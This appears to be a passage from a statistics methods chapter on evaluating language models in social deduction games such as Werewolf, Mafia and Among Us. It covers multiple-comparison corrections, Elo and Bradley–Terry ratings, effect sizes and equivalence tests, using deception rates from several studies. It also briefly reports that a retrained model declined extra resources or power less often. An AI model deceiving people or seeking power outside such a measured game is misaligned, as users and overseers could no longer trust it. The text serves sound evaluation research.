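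To estimate a specificity near 90% to within 5 points, people would have to label about 140 runs without deception for each model. The baseline experiment has only 107 such runs across all eight models, and none for three of them. The runs in which all agents knew that somebody was informed could supply many more, because most models became honest there. But agents in those runs press each other to reveal what they know, which may make honesty easier for the judges to recognize than in the baseline game.

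## Comparing many models: multiple tests, Elo and role-adjusted ratings

Eight models make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If all eight were equal and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 51%. This is lower than the 76% for 28 independent tests because the pairs overlap, so a model with a lucky run of games looks better than several others at once. Mandujano Reyes found the same pattern in a simulation of four equal models, where the six uncorrected tests gave a false positive in 19% of studies, compared with 26% for independent tests.

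A researcher who compares eight models, sees the results and then tests only the pair with the widest gap has in effect tested all 28 pairs. Even if all eight models have a true deception rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by 20 points on average when each model plays 49 runs.

### Corrections for many pairs

*Bonferroni's correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0018 for 28 pairs. The difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna in Four Bridges (p = 0.006) is not significant at this threshold. The matching 99.8% confidence interval runs from −2 to 53 points, compared with 9 to 45 for the 95% interval.

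Casey and colleagues' counts of deceptive runs are enough to calculate Fisher's p-value for every pair. Eighteen pairs pass Bonferroni's threshold. The table lists the pairs around the cut-off in order of p-value, with the thresholds of two less strict methods.

| Place | Pair | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0009 | 0.0045 | 0.032 |
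| 19 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0061 | 0.0050 | 0.034 |
| 20–22 | GPT-5.6 Sol and each model that always deceived | 0.056 | 0.0056–0.0071 | 0.036–0.039 |
| 23 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.0083 | 0.041 |

*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can rise because each real difference already found leaves one fewer pair that could produce a false positive. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, as Bonferroni's correction does, and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's. Here it stops at the GLM-5.2 and Luna pair, whose p-value is 0.001 above the threshold.

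The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of claimed differences that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last place $i$ where the p-value is at most $0.05\,i/28$, and claims a difference for every pair up to that place. This gives 19 differences, including the one between GLM-5.2 and Luna. The usual proof requires tests that are independent or positively related, and pairs that share models do not fully meet this condition. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence. Its threshold at place 19 is 0.0086, and the difference between GLM-5.2 and Luna passes that too.

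Holm's method suits a published ranking, where readers may quote any single comparison. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many models or prompts, if a second set of games will check the differences it finds.

A permutation-based correction takes the overlap between tests into account:

1. Shuffle the model labels among the runs, within the limits of the schedule.
2. Calculate the differences for all 28 pairs and keep only the largest.
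3. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the value that the largest difference exceeds in 5% of the shuffles as the threshold for every pair.

For eight models with equally variable scores, the threshold is about 3.03 standard errors, compared with 3.12 for Bonferroni. Tukey's test gives the same number by formula for balanced designs. The gain is much larger when the tests are strongly correlated, as when a researcher compares two models on ten deception scores from the same games. The method suits Four Bridges poorly because shuffling mixes all eight models, three of which had results that never varied, and so underestimates how much the results of GLM-5.2 and Luna vary. It would put their 28.6-point difference right at the threshold.

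Naming a few comparisons in advance requires fewer games than any correction for all pairs. A single comparison needs 388 games per model to tell 50% from 60%. With Bonferroni's correction, that rises to about 517 for three comparisons and about 777 for all 28 pairs. Comparing every other model with one baseline takes seven tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0071. If Casey and colleagues had named Luna as the baseline before the first run, its difference from GLM-5.2 would have been significant.

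### Tests of all models at once

An overall test has the null hypothesis that all the models are equal. For separate games with yes-or-no results, the usual choice is a chi-squared test on the table of counts. For matched games it is *Cochran's Q*, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models. If $k$ models play the same deals, model $j$ wins $C_j$ of them, $R_i$ models win on deal $i$, and there are $N$ wins in total, then

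$$Q=\frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum_j C_j^2-N^2\right)}{kN-\sum_i R_i^2},$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom when there are enough deals.

Suppose models A, B and C play the werewolves on the same 20 deals. All three win on 4 deals and all three lose on 5. A alone wins on 5, B alone on 1 and C alone on 1. Only A and B win on 3, and only A and C win on 1. The totals are 13, 8 and 6 wins, so Cochran's $Q$ = 156/22 = 7.1 and p = 0.03. But McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125 for A against B, 0.039 for A against C and 0.69 for B against C, and none of these is significant after Holm's correction. We can therefore conclude that the models are not all equal, but not which ones differ.

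A repeated-measures analysis of variance compares the models' mean scores, such as the share of deceptive statements, after removing differences between deals. The Friedman test does the same with ranks within each deal, and for yes-or-no results it is identical to Cochran's Q. Mixed models, the multilevel models described earlier, can handle missing games and scenarios used several times.

Accounting for differences between shared items can matter a great deal. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models on shared questions, the overall test gave p = 0.0005 when it accounted for the questions and p = 0.013 when it ignored them. In the follow-up comparisons, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three depended on the analysis, because a mixed model gave it p = 0.0034, just above the cut-off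 of 0.0033.

Mandujano Reyes recommends an overall test before any claim about pairs. This is harmless, but the pairwise tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons. In Four Bridges, the chi-squared statistic is 191 with seven degrees of freedom, and more than half of it comes from GPT-5.6 Terra, which deceived far less than the rest. An outlier like this makes the overall test significant even if the other seven models are equal, and the 21 comparisons among those seven would often produce a false positive if uncorrected. A researcher who applies Holm's method to the pairs doesn't need the overall test.

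### From win probabilities to Elo

When models play each other, a rating can summarize all the pairs with one number per model. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each model a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{A beats B})=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}.$$

The odds that A wins are then $s_A/s_B$. Writing $R=400\log_{10}s$ turns this ratio into a difference and gives the formula behind *Elo* ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess:

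$$\Pr(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only gaps have a meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary.

There are two ways to estimate the ratings. A maximum-likelihood fit uses all games together and chooses ratings for which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Traditional Elo updates the ratings after every game,

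$$R_A\leftarrow R_A+K\,(\text{result}-\text{expected result}),$$

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This suits human players, whose strength changes over time. For a fixed model it makes the rating depend on the order of the games. With $K$ = 32, if A wins the first five games and B the next five, B finishes about 50 points ahead. Tournaments between fixed models should therefore use the maximum-likelihood fit.

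An Elo rating is no more precise than the win rate used to compute it. If A beats B in 7 of 10 games, the Elo gap is $400\log_{10}(7/3)$ = 147 points. The Wilson interval for the win rate is 40% to 89%, which the same formula converts to a gap of −73 to 367 points. For two nearly equal models, estimating the gap to within ±50 points takes about 185 games.

### Where simple ratings break down

**Unbeaten models.** If A wins all ten games, every increase in its rating improves the fit, so the maximum-likelihood rating is infinite. Software still reports a finite rating because it adds imaginary games or a prior. Adding half a win and half a loss gives a gap of 529 points, while adding one of each gives 417. The Wilson interval gives only a lower limit for the gap, 166 points. The same problem arises if a group of models never loses to the others.

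**Unequal schedules.** Unlike raw win rates, Bradley–Terry ratings adjust for opponents' strength. They compare models that haven't played each other through chains of games against other models, which makes the comparison less precise. If A and C have each played only B, ten times, and all three are about equal, the margin of error on the rating difference between A and C is ±304 points, compared with ±215 if A and C had played each other ten times. The comparison also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C too.

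Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for cycles in Game Arena's Werewolf results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They counted one model as beating another if it won more often than it lost against that model. The full set of 31,472 games contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained an average of two each. Cycles in a small tournament are therefore weak evidence that models really have a rock-paper-scissors relation.

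In an eight-player game of Werewolf, a werewolf's result depends on its partner and six opponents. If all eight players are different models, one game provides 12 winner-loser pairs but only one independent result. Averaging over teammates also brings the ratings closer together. In Game Arena, the best and worst models are 151 Elo points apart in Werewolf and 1,325 points apart in chess, where each model plays alone. The games differ in other ways, but part of that gap must arise because one player in eight has little control over the result.

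**Unequal roles.** The village's win rates in Game Arena's self-play games correspond to an advantage of 47 Elo points under the adopted rules and 176 under the standard ones. The simplest adjustment adds a constant $\gamma$ for the werewolf role, as chess statisticians do for the white pieces. A fuller one gives each model two ratings:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{wolves win})=\gamma+w_i-v_j,$$

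where $w_i$ is the skill of model $i$ as the werewolves and $v_j$ the skill of model $j$ as the village.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) introduced an Among Us test with a rating called Deception Elo, but any rating based only on impostor wins is a poor measure of deceit, which is the weakness Mirakhor found.

### GPT-5's 96.7% on Foaster's leaderboard

Foaster.ai, a French startup, ranked seven models on six-player Werewolf, with two werewolves and four villagers. The Decoder, a news site, reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games and reached an Elo rating of 1,492, compared with 63.3% and 1,261 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

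The article reports both a total of 210 games and ten games per role for every pair, which would make 420. Seven models make 21 pairs, so the total fits ten games per pair. Each model would then have played 60 games, and the published win rates match whole numbers of wins: 58 for GPT-5, 38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 for GPT-oss-120B, which came last with 15%. The Wilson interval for 58 wins out of 60 is 89% to 99%, so GPT-5's lead in this group is secure.

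The Elo points are less reliable. Under the formula above, the published ratings predict that GPT-5 would win about 87% of its games, or 52 out of 60. They also predict too few wins for Gemini 2.5 Pro and too many for GPT-oss-120B. A maximum-likelihood fit would match all three models' actual win totals. The published ratings were probably updated after each game and had not moved far enough from their starting value, which makes the models look more evenly matched than their results show.

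The order of the models in the middle of the table is not reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2 have ratings from 1,188 down to 1,130. With ten games per pair, the margin of error for the difference between two such models is at least ±115 points, about twice the spread of all four. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is within that margin.

Foaster also gives separate ratings for werewolves and villagers. If the roles were balanced, each rating is based on 30 games. GPT-5 lost twice overall, so it lost at most once in at least one role. If its opponents were all equally strong, a 28–2 record implies a lead of 458 points, 29–1 implies 585, and 30–0 puts no upper limit on the lead, so a single game can change such a rating by more than 100 points.

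The same caution applies to Foaster's deception scores. Kimi-K2's rate of successful manipulation as a werewolf fell from 53% on the first day to 30% on the second. Foaster attributes the drop to the growing amount of information. If both figures are shares of 30 games, a simple comparison gives p = 0.12. The two rates may also describe different sets of games, because games that end early have no second day.

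### Mini-Mafia: one ability for each role

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) simplified Mafia until a short formula could describe it. Their version, Mini-Mafia, has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager's vote decides the outcome.

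If model $i$ plays the mafioso, $j$ the detective and $k$ the villager, the probability $p$ that the mafia wins is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ijk})=v_k\,(m_i-d_j),$$

where $m$ stands for deceiving, $d$ for disclosing what the detective knows, and $v$ for the villager's sensitivity to the difference. Costa and Vicente derive this from three assumptions:

1. The result depends on $m$ and $d$ only through the gap $m-d$.
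2. With no gap, the villager votes at random and $p$ = 50%.
3. A villager with $v$ = 0 also votes at random.

To second order, a general function of $v$ and the gap has a constant and terms in $v$, the gap, their squares and their product. The second assumption removes the constant and the terms that contain only $v$. The third removes the terms that contain only the gap, which leaves the product. With a gap of 1, the mafia wins 73% of games if $v$ = 1 and 88% if $v$ = 2.

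Adding a constant to every $m$ and $d$ changes nothing, and neither does doubling every $m$ and $d$ while halving every $v$, so Costa and Vicente fixed the scale by setting the average $m$ to 0 and the average $v$ to 1. With ten models, this leaves 28 of the 30 numbers free. They estimated these numbers with normal priors from 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations of models.

The ranking differs by role. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, voting correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, no better than a coin toss. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed its finding in the first round in 99.8% of games. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst detective and never revealed its role in 69.9% of games. A low $d$ can therefore result from a model staying silent rather than arguing badly.

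To test the formula, Costa and Vicente repeatedly left out a fifth of the combinations and predicted them from the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than predicting 50% every time. That baseline is easy to beat, and a fairer one would add up a separate effect for each role. With 100 games per combination, chance alone accounts for up to 0.0025 of the error, so the formula's own predictions were typically off by about 7 percentage points. Every combination tested had the same model in at least two roles, so the 720 combinations of three different models remain untested.

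The parameter $v$ measures how strongly a model playing the villager responds to the more persuasive argument, so a higher $v$ counts as good detection only when the detective makes that argument. When the mafioso is more persuasive, a higher $v$ makes the villager wrong more often.

### Role advantages in *MINDGAMES*

The role advantage in *MINDGAMES* requires no model of the game. If $w_{m,r}$ is the win rate of model $m$ in role $r$, then

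$$A_{m,r}=w_{m,r}-\bar w_m,$$

where $\bar w_m$ is the model's average over its roles, with equal weights. In the benchmark's six-player Mafia, the mafia role had a consistently positive advantage, and the doctor, detective and villager roles mostly a negative one.

This number describes roles and cannot rank models, because each model's advantages add up to zero across roles. It also makes the imbalance between the sides look larger than it is. If the mafia wins 60% of games, an average model has win rates of 60%, 40%, 40% and 40% in the four roles, for a mean of 45%. Its advantage as a mafioso is then 15 points, although the mafia is only 10 points above an even chance. To compare models, researchers should instead take each model's win rate in a role and subtract the average win rate of all models in that role.

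Neither version removes the effect of failures. Half of the 882 Mafia games in the final round contained at least one error, and the top model in the small-model division had an opponent make an error in 129 of its 130 games. *MINDGAMES* proposes as a rule of thumb that a ranking reflects surviving other players' failures more than skill if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that break off typically do so before half their expected length.

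### Game Arena's game-theoretic rating

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate Werewolf models through a second, imaginary game with three players. One player picks a role $r$, and the other two pick models A and B. If $v(A,r)$ is model A's win rate in that role over all recorded games, the payoffs are

$$u_A=v(A,r)-v(B,r),\qquad u_B=-u_A,\qquad u_{\text{role}}=|u_A|.$$

The role player gains by picking roles in which the models differ most, so a role in which all models win equally often gets little weight.

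The researchers next find a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of a role and two models. When a combination is drawn and each player is told only their own part of it, no player would gain by switching to a different choice. Many distributions may qualify, so the researchers use the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as widely as possible. A Nash equilibrium could put all its probability on a single role, which would make the ratings depend on the noise in that role's results. A model's rating is its average payoff when opponents and roles are drawn from the chosen correlated equilibrium.

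To calculate the intervals, they bootstrap whole games 1,000 times and recalculate the win rates, the equilibrium and the ratings each time. The table compares the resulting ratings with Elo and with ranks from Ranked Pairs, a voting method that orders the models by their head-to-head margins.

| Model | Game-theoretic rating, % | Elo | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) | 1 |
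| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) | 2 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) | 2 to 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) | 3 to 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) | 6 to 7 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) | 6 to 7 |
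| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) | 8 |

All the methods rank the models in the same order. The game-theoretic rating separates Gemini 3 Flash from GPT-5.2 better than Elo does, but Elo better separates GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Grok models from each other. These figures only partly support the claim by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues that the game-theoretic rating has tighter intervals and separates the models better. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro is very narrow, a tenth as wide as GPT-5 mini's, probably because the opponent drawn from the equilibrium is often Gemini 3 Pro itself, and a model's payoff against itself is always zero.

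Before solving for the equilibrium, the researchers replace each difference in win rates with the probability that A's rate would exceed B's in a random draw, so that noisy roles count less. It is unclear whether this probability depends on the number of games played. They define the draw's standard deviation as $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which is the standard deviation of a single game's result. Taken literally, this gives a probability of 56% for win rates of 60% and 50%, however many games were played. The standard error would make more sense here because it shrinks as the number of games grows.

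### What a hundred games can support

The table assumes eight models unless otherwise noted. The margins are for the gap between two equal models, with 100 games spread evenly over all pairs.

| Rating | Numbers to estimate | With 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with a role constant | 8 | ±68 Elo points for two models, ±118 for four, ±180 for eight |
| Separate wolf and village ratings | 15 | About ±190 points per role for four models, ±270 for eight |
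| Mini-Mafia formula | 22 | Too few games, except for two or three models in that game |
| Role advantages or game-theoretic rating | 32 win rates | Easy to calculate, but mostly noise |

Bradley–Terry with a role constant is the realistic choice for comparing two to four models. A normal prior on each rating, with a standard deviation of about 170 points, keeps the ratings finite. Separate ratings for each role also need a prior that pulls a model's two ratings towards each other unless the games show a difference.

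The game-theoretic rating needs far more data. In 100 eight-player games, each of eight models would be the seer about 12 times, which gives a margin of ±28 percentage points for its win rate as seer alone. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried a related task, rating pairs of models as teammates, with 31,472 games. Nearly half of the possible comparisons between pairs still had no data, and the ranking was inconclusive.

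About a hundred games can be enough to rate one new model against opponents whose ratings are already known. *MINDGAMES* does this with 96 games of Mafia, keeping the reference models' ratings fixed and updating only the new model's. Because this leaves out the uncertainty in the reference ratings, the interval around the new model's rating is somewhat too narrow.

### Reporting ranks that the data cannot settle

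A ranking from first to eighth doesn't show which places are uncertain, but the pairwise tests can give each model a range of ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly below it. The ranges for Four Bridges using Holm's method are shown below, where rank 1 is the most deceptive.

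| Model | Deceptive runs out of 49 | Letters | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | a | 1 to 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 | a | 1 to 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 49 | a | 1 to 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | a b | 1 to 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | b c | 4 to 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | c | 5 to 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | c | 5 to 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | d | 8 |

The eight ranges are all correct at once with at least 95% confidence. Game Arena's table gives a bootstrap rank interval for each model separately, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong is higher.

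In this common shorthand, two models that share a letter do not differ significantly, but they are not necessarily equal. GPT-5.6 Sol shares one letter with Claude Opus 5 and another with GLM-5.2, but Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 differ significantly, so the three cannot all be equal. GLM-5.2 and Luna share the letter c although their observed rates are 29 points apart.

Overlapping intervals are as misleading for ratings as they were for the deception rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In Game Arena's table, the Elo intervals of Gemini 3 Flash (116 to 132) and Claude Opus 4.5 (103 to 119) overlap. But the ratings differ by 14 points, which is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent, so a test of this pair alone would be significant. The evidence is probably stronger than that, because all the ratings are measured relative to GPT-5 mini, which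 the researchers fixed at zero. Any error in estimating GPT-5 mini's strength widens every other model's interval but cancels out of the gap between two models. A leaderboard should therefore publish intervals for the gaps between neighboring models, calculated from the same bootstrap samples, next to the interval for each rating.

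## Reporting effect sizes, uncertainty and null results

Researchers can express the same difference between two models in several ways, and some make it look much larger than others. In Four Bridges, GLM-5.2 deceived in 38 of its 49 runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 24 of 49. GLM-5.2's rate was 29 percentage points higher than Luna's, or 1.6 times as high, and its odds of deceiving were 3.6 times as high.

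### Effect sizes for rates

The table compares four effect sizes for this pair, where $p_A$ is GLM-5.2's deception rate and $p_B$ is Luna's.

| Effect size | Formula | Range | GLM-5.2 against Luna, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | $p_A-p_B$ | −100 to 100 points | 29 points (9 to 45) |
| Risk ratio | $p_A/p_B$ | 0 to infinity | 1.58 (1.15 to 2.19) |
| Odds ratio | $\dfrac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$ | 0 to infinity | 3.6 (1.5 to 8.6) |
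| Cohen's h | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B}$ | −3.14 to 3.14 | 0.60 (0.21 to 1.00) |

The weakness of reporting the difference in deception rates is that its importance depends on the starting rate. A 5-point rise from 1% to 6% makes deception six times as common, while a rise from 50% to 55% hardly changes how one would treat the model.

The risk ratio captures that contrast, but it depends on which outcome the researcher counts. GLM-5.2 had 1.58 times as many deceptive runs as Luna, and Luna had 2.27 times as many runs without deception as GLM-5.2. The ratio also can't be large when the lower rate is high. Luna deceived in 49% of its runs, so even a model that always deceived would have a ratio of only 2.04 relative to Luna.

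The odds ratio treats both outcomes alike, because swapping them only inverts it, and logistic regression produces it directly. But many readers would misread an odds ratio of 3.6 as meaning that GLM-5.2 was 3.6 times as likely to deceive. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when both models' deception rates are low.

The odds ratio also fails when a model deceives in every run. Claude Opus 5 deceived in all 49 of its runs, so its odds are 49 to 0 and its odds ratio against GLM-5.2 is infinite. Software usually avoids this by adding half a run to each of the four counts, which gives an odds ratio of 30. Adding a whole run gives 15 and adding a tenth of a run gives 143, so the result depends almost entirely on the size of the correction. The difference in deception rates is 22 percentage points, with an interval from 11 to 36, and needs no correction.

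Cohen's h stays finite when a rate is 0% or 100%, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ games per model, whatever the rates. That makes it convenient for planning a study. It is hard to interpret, though, because an h of 0.60 can mean 49% against 78%, 5% against 25%, or 91% against 100%.

A report should lead with the two rates and their difference in percentage points, with an interval. A reader can turn the difference into a count (29 more deceptive runs in every hundred) and work out the other three effect sizes from the rates. If both rates are below about 10%, the report should give the risk ratio next to the difference. An odds ratio from a regression is worth giving for readers who want to check the model, but the researcher should convert it into percentage points first.

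### Effect sizes for scores

For scores such as the share of deceptive statements in each game, the usual effect size is the standardized mean difference. It divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of the scores. Small samples overstate it on average, so *Hedges' g* includes a correction:

$$g=\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_A+n_B)-9}\right)\frac{\bar y_A-\bar y_B}{s_p},\qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2+(n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}.$$

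In the earlier example of four games per model, A made 24, 22, 20 and 15 deceptive statements out of 30, and B made 17, 14, 10 and 6. The averages differ by 28.3 percentage points and the pooled standard deviation $s_p$ is 14.5 points, a ratio of 1.95. Multiplying this by 0.87, the correction for eight games, gives a g of 1.7.

There is no upper limit to g, and its main weakness is that its denominator, the standard deviation between games, depends on game length. Part of the variation between games comes from having only 30 statements in each. If the games were twice as long, the averages would be the same but the scores would vary less, and g would rise to about 1.9. Two studies of equally deceptive models can therefore get different values of g if one used longer games. The plain difference is better for a score with a natural unit, such as a share of statements. The standardized difference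 is mainly useful for combining studies that used different scales.

The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a random game by A has a higher score than a random game by B, with ties counting half. It runs from 0 to 1, and the *rank-biserial correlation* rescales it to run from −1 to 1:

$$PS=\Pr(Y_A>Y_B)+\tfrac12\Pr(Y_A=Y_B),\qquad r=2\,PS-1.$$

In the example, A's score is higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of games, so PS is 0.94 and r is 0.88. Both measures use only the order of the scores, so they suit ordered ratings but ignore how far apart the scores are. PS would be 1 even if every game by A had only one more deceptive statement than B's most deceptive game. With yes-or-no results, r is the difference between the two rates.

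### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose one model has a true win rate of 60% and another 50%, and each plays 49 games. The difference between their observed win rates has a standard error of 10 points, so it is significant only if it is about 20 points or more. Any significant difference in favor of the better model is therefore at least about twice the true difference.

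In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a significant result with the wrong sign a *type S error* and one with the wrong magnitude a *type M error*. They measure type M error with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The table shows their calculation for the example, using a normal approximation.

| Games per model | Power | Average significant difference (true: 10 points) | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
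|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 38 points | 5% |
| 49 | 17% | 25 points | 1% |
| 100 | 30% | 18 points | 0.1% |
| 388 | 80% | 11 points | almost none |

According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggerated effect sizes become a problem when power falls below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it falls below about 10%. Most deception-game studies have enough games to get the direction of a 10-point gap right, but not enough for a significant result to estimate its size accurately.

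Even with a large sample, a significant result can be misleading if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios had typically found differences of around 1 percentage point, ranging from less than 0.3 to about 2 points in ordinary conditions. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the size of the difference eightfold on average.

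The calculation needs an assumed true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. A significant observed effect is probably too large, so using it would make the study look more powerful than it was. There are few earlier studies of deception games to draw on, so a researcher should try several values. If the true gap between GLM-5.2 and Luna were 15 points, significant estimates from 49 runs per model would average about 25 points. The observed gap of 29 points is therefore weak evidence against a true gap of 15, especially since this pair stands out among 28.

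Kaplan's study of retrained models has an example of this kind of shrinkage. In a pilot test of seven traits, a model trained on harmful medical advice turned down extra resources or power about 18 points less often than before. Because the pilot had singled out this trait, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the drop was 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17). The pilot's interval was wide (7 to 30 points), so chance alone could explain the difference between the two estimates. Still, Kaplan was right to choose the comparison with one set of data and estimate it with another. A tournament can do the same by replaying its most striking pair on new seeds.

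Gelman and Carlin also object to planning a study around the smallest difference that would matter, the rule recommended earlier for choosing the number of games. The true difference may be smaller still, in which case a significant result will exaggerate it. That is a good reason to read significant results cautiously, but the rule is still useful. A study planned this way can usually detect a difference that matters, and if it finds none, its interval will be narrow enough to be informative.

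### Null results and equivalence tests

Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 29 of 49 runs, five more than Luna, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.4. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 29. The data therefore count against Sonnet being more than 29 points more deceptive than Luna or more than 9 points less deceptive, but they are compatible with a gap as large as the one between GLM-5.2 and Luna. "No significant difference" would be a poor summary because it omits this range.

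To claim that two models are practically the same, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. It starts from a margin $m$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and uses two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is $-m$ or lower, and the other the hypothesis that it is $m$ or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within the margin. This happens when

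$$\hat d-1.645\,\text{SE}>-m\quad\text{and}\quad\hat d+1.645\,\text{SE}<m,$$

that is, when the whole 90% interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. A 90% interval is enough because the true difference can be beyond only one end of the margin, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most 5%.

The 90% interval for the difference between Sonnet and Luna runs from −6 to 26 points, so 49 runs each are too few to establish either a significant difference or equivalence within 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both deceived in every run, and the 90% interval for their difference is about ±5.2 points. They would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points and narrowly fail one with a margin of 5. Casey and colleagues did not set a margin in advance, so anyone who picks one now can get either result.

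Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes more games than researchers expect. If both have a true rate of 50%, showing with 80% power that they are within 10 points of each other takes about 430 games per model, and showing that they are within 5 points takes about 1,700. If both true rates are near 95%, the 10-point margin takes only about 80 games per model, because results vary less at that rate.

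Kaplan (2026) built such a test into *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* from the start. The experiment tested whether ways of making a language model cheaper to run make its answers worse. A judge model rated answers to 220 prompts from 1 to 7. For each prompt, Kaplan sampled the original model twice and each cheaper version once, then subtracted the average of the two original ratings from the cheaper version's rating. Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points before the run.

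Like Kaplan's study of retrained models, the design includes a null test that compares two samples from the original model. They differed by −0.05 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.08). A second null test runs the original model through *speculative decoding*, in which a smaller model proposes tokens and the original accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. A difference would therefore mean a fault in the software, and the test exposed two faults during development. In the final run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference was 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16).

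On a second model, from Meta, the same null test gave a difference of −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This difference is statistically significant, but it also passes the equivalence test, because the whole interval lies within 0.3 points of zero. It is too small to matter by Kaplan's standard, whether chance or a small fault produced it. With enough data, even trivial differences become significant, so an equivalence margin is useful for large tournaments as well as for null results.

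A null result is also more convincing if the method can detect a real difference. Kaplan therefore included two versions of the model that skip some layers and had lost quality in earlier tests. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although they were about twice as large as predicted. In a deception game, a prompt known to change a model's behavior could serve as this check.

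Two models can be equivalent on average but differ on individual tasks. The model passed the equivalence test overall when its weights were stored with 4 bits each instead of 16. With 3 bits, it lost only 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but 1.1 on harder mathematics. Two models that deceive equally often overall could likewise differ greatly in one role or scenario, and testing each role or scenario separately takes more games. Kaplan needed 220 prompts for an overall interval of ±0.11 points, and about 40 prompts per subject for an interval of ±0.3 points in each.

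A researcher who did not set a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own standard. Kaplan reported this margin for the retrained models and stated that the 5-point reference line had not been fixed before the measurements. Among the comparisons that showed no clear change, the smallest margins ranged from 2.5 to 9.2 points, so some were good evidence of little or no change and others were imprecise.

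### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 9 to 45 points for GLM-5.2 and Luna reflects chance variation in what players said and how the models responded. It would narrow towards zero width as both models played more games under the same conditions. It does not account for how the result might change with another prompt, other opponents, different rules, another scaffold or a later version of either model.

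These omitted sources of variation can be larger than the interval. The table gives some measured sizes.

| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Server running the same model | Up to about 3 points in the rate of acceptable answers (Kaplan) |
| Reasoning switched on or off | A drop of 1 point became a drop of 30 (Kaplan) |
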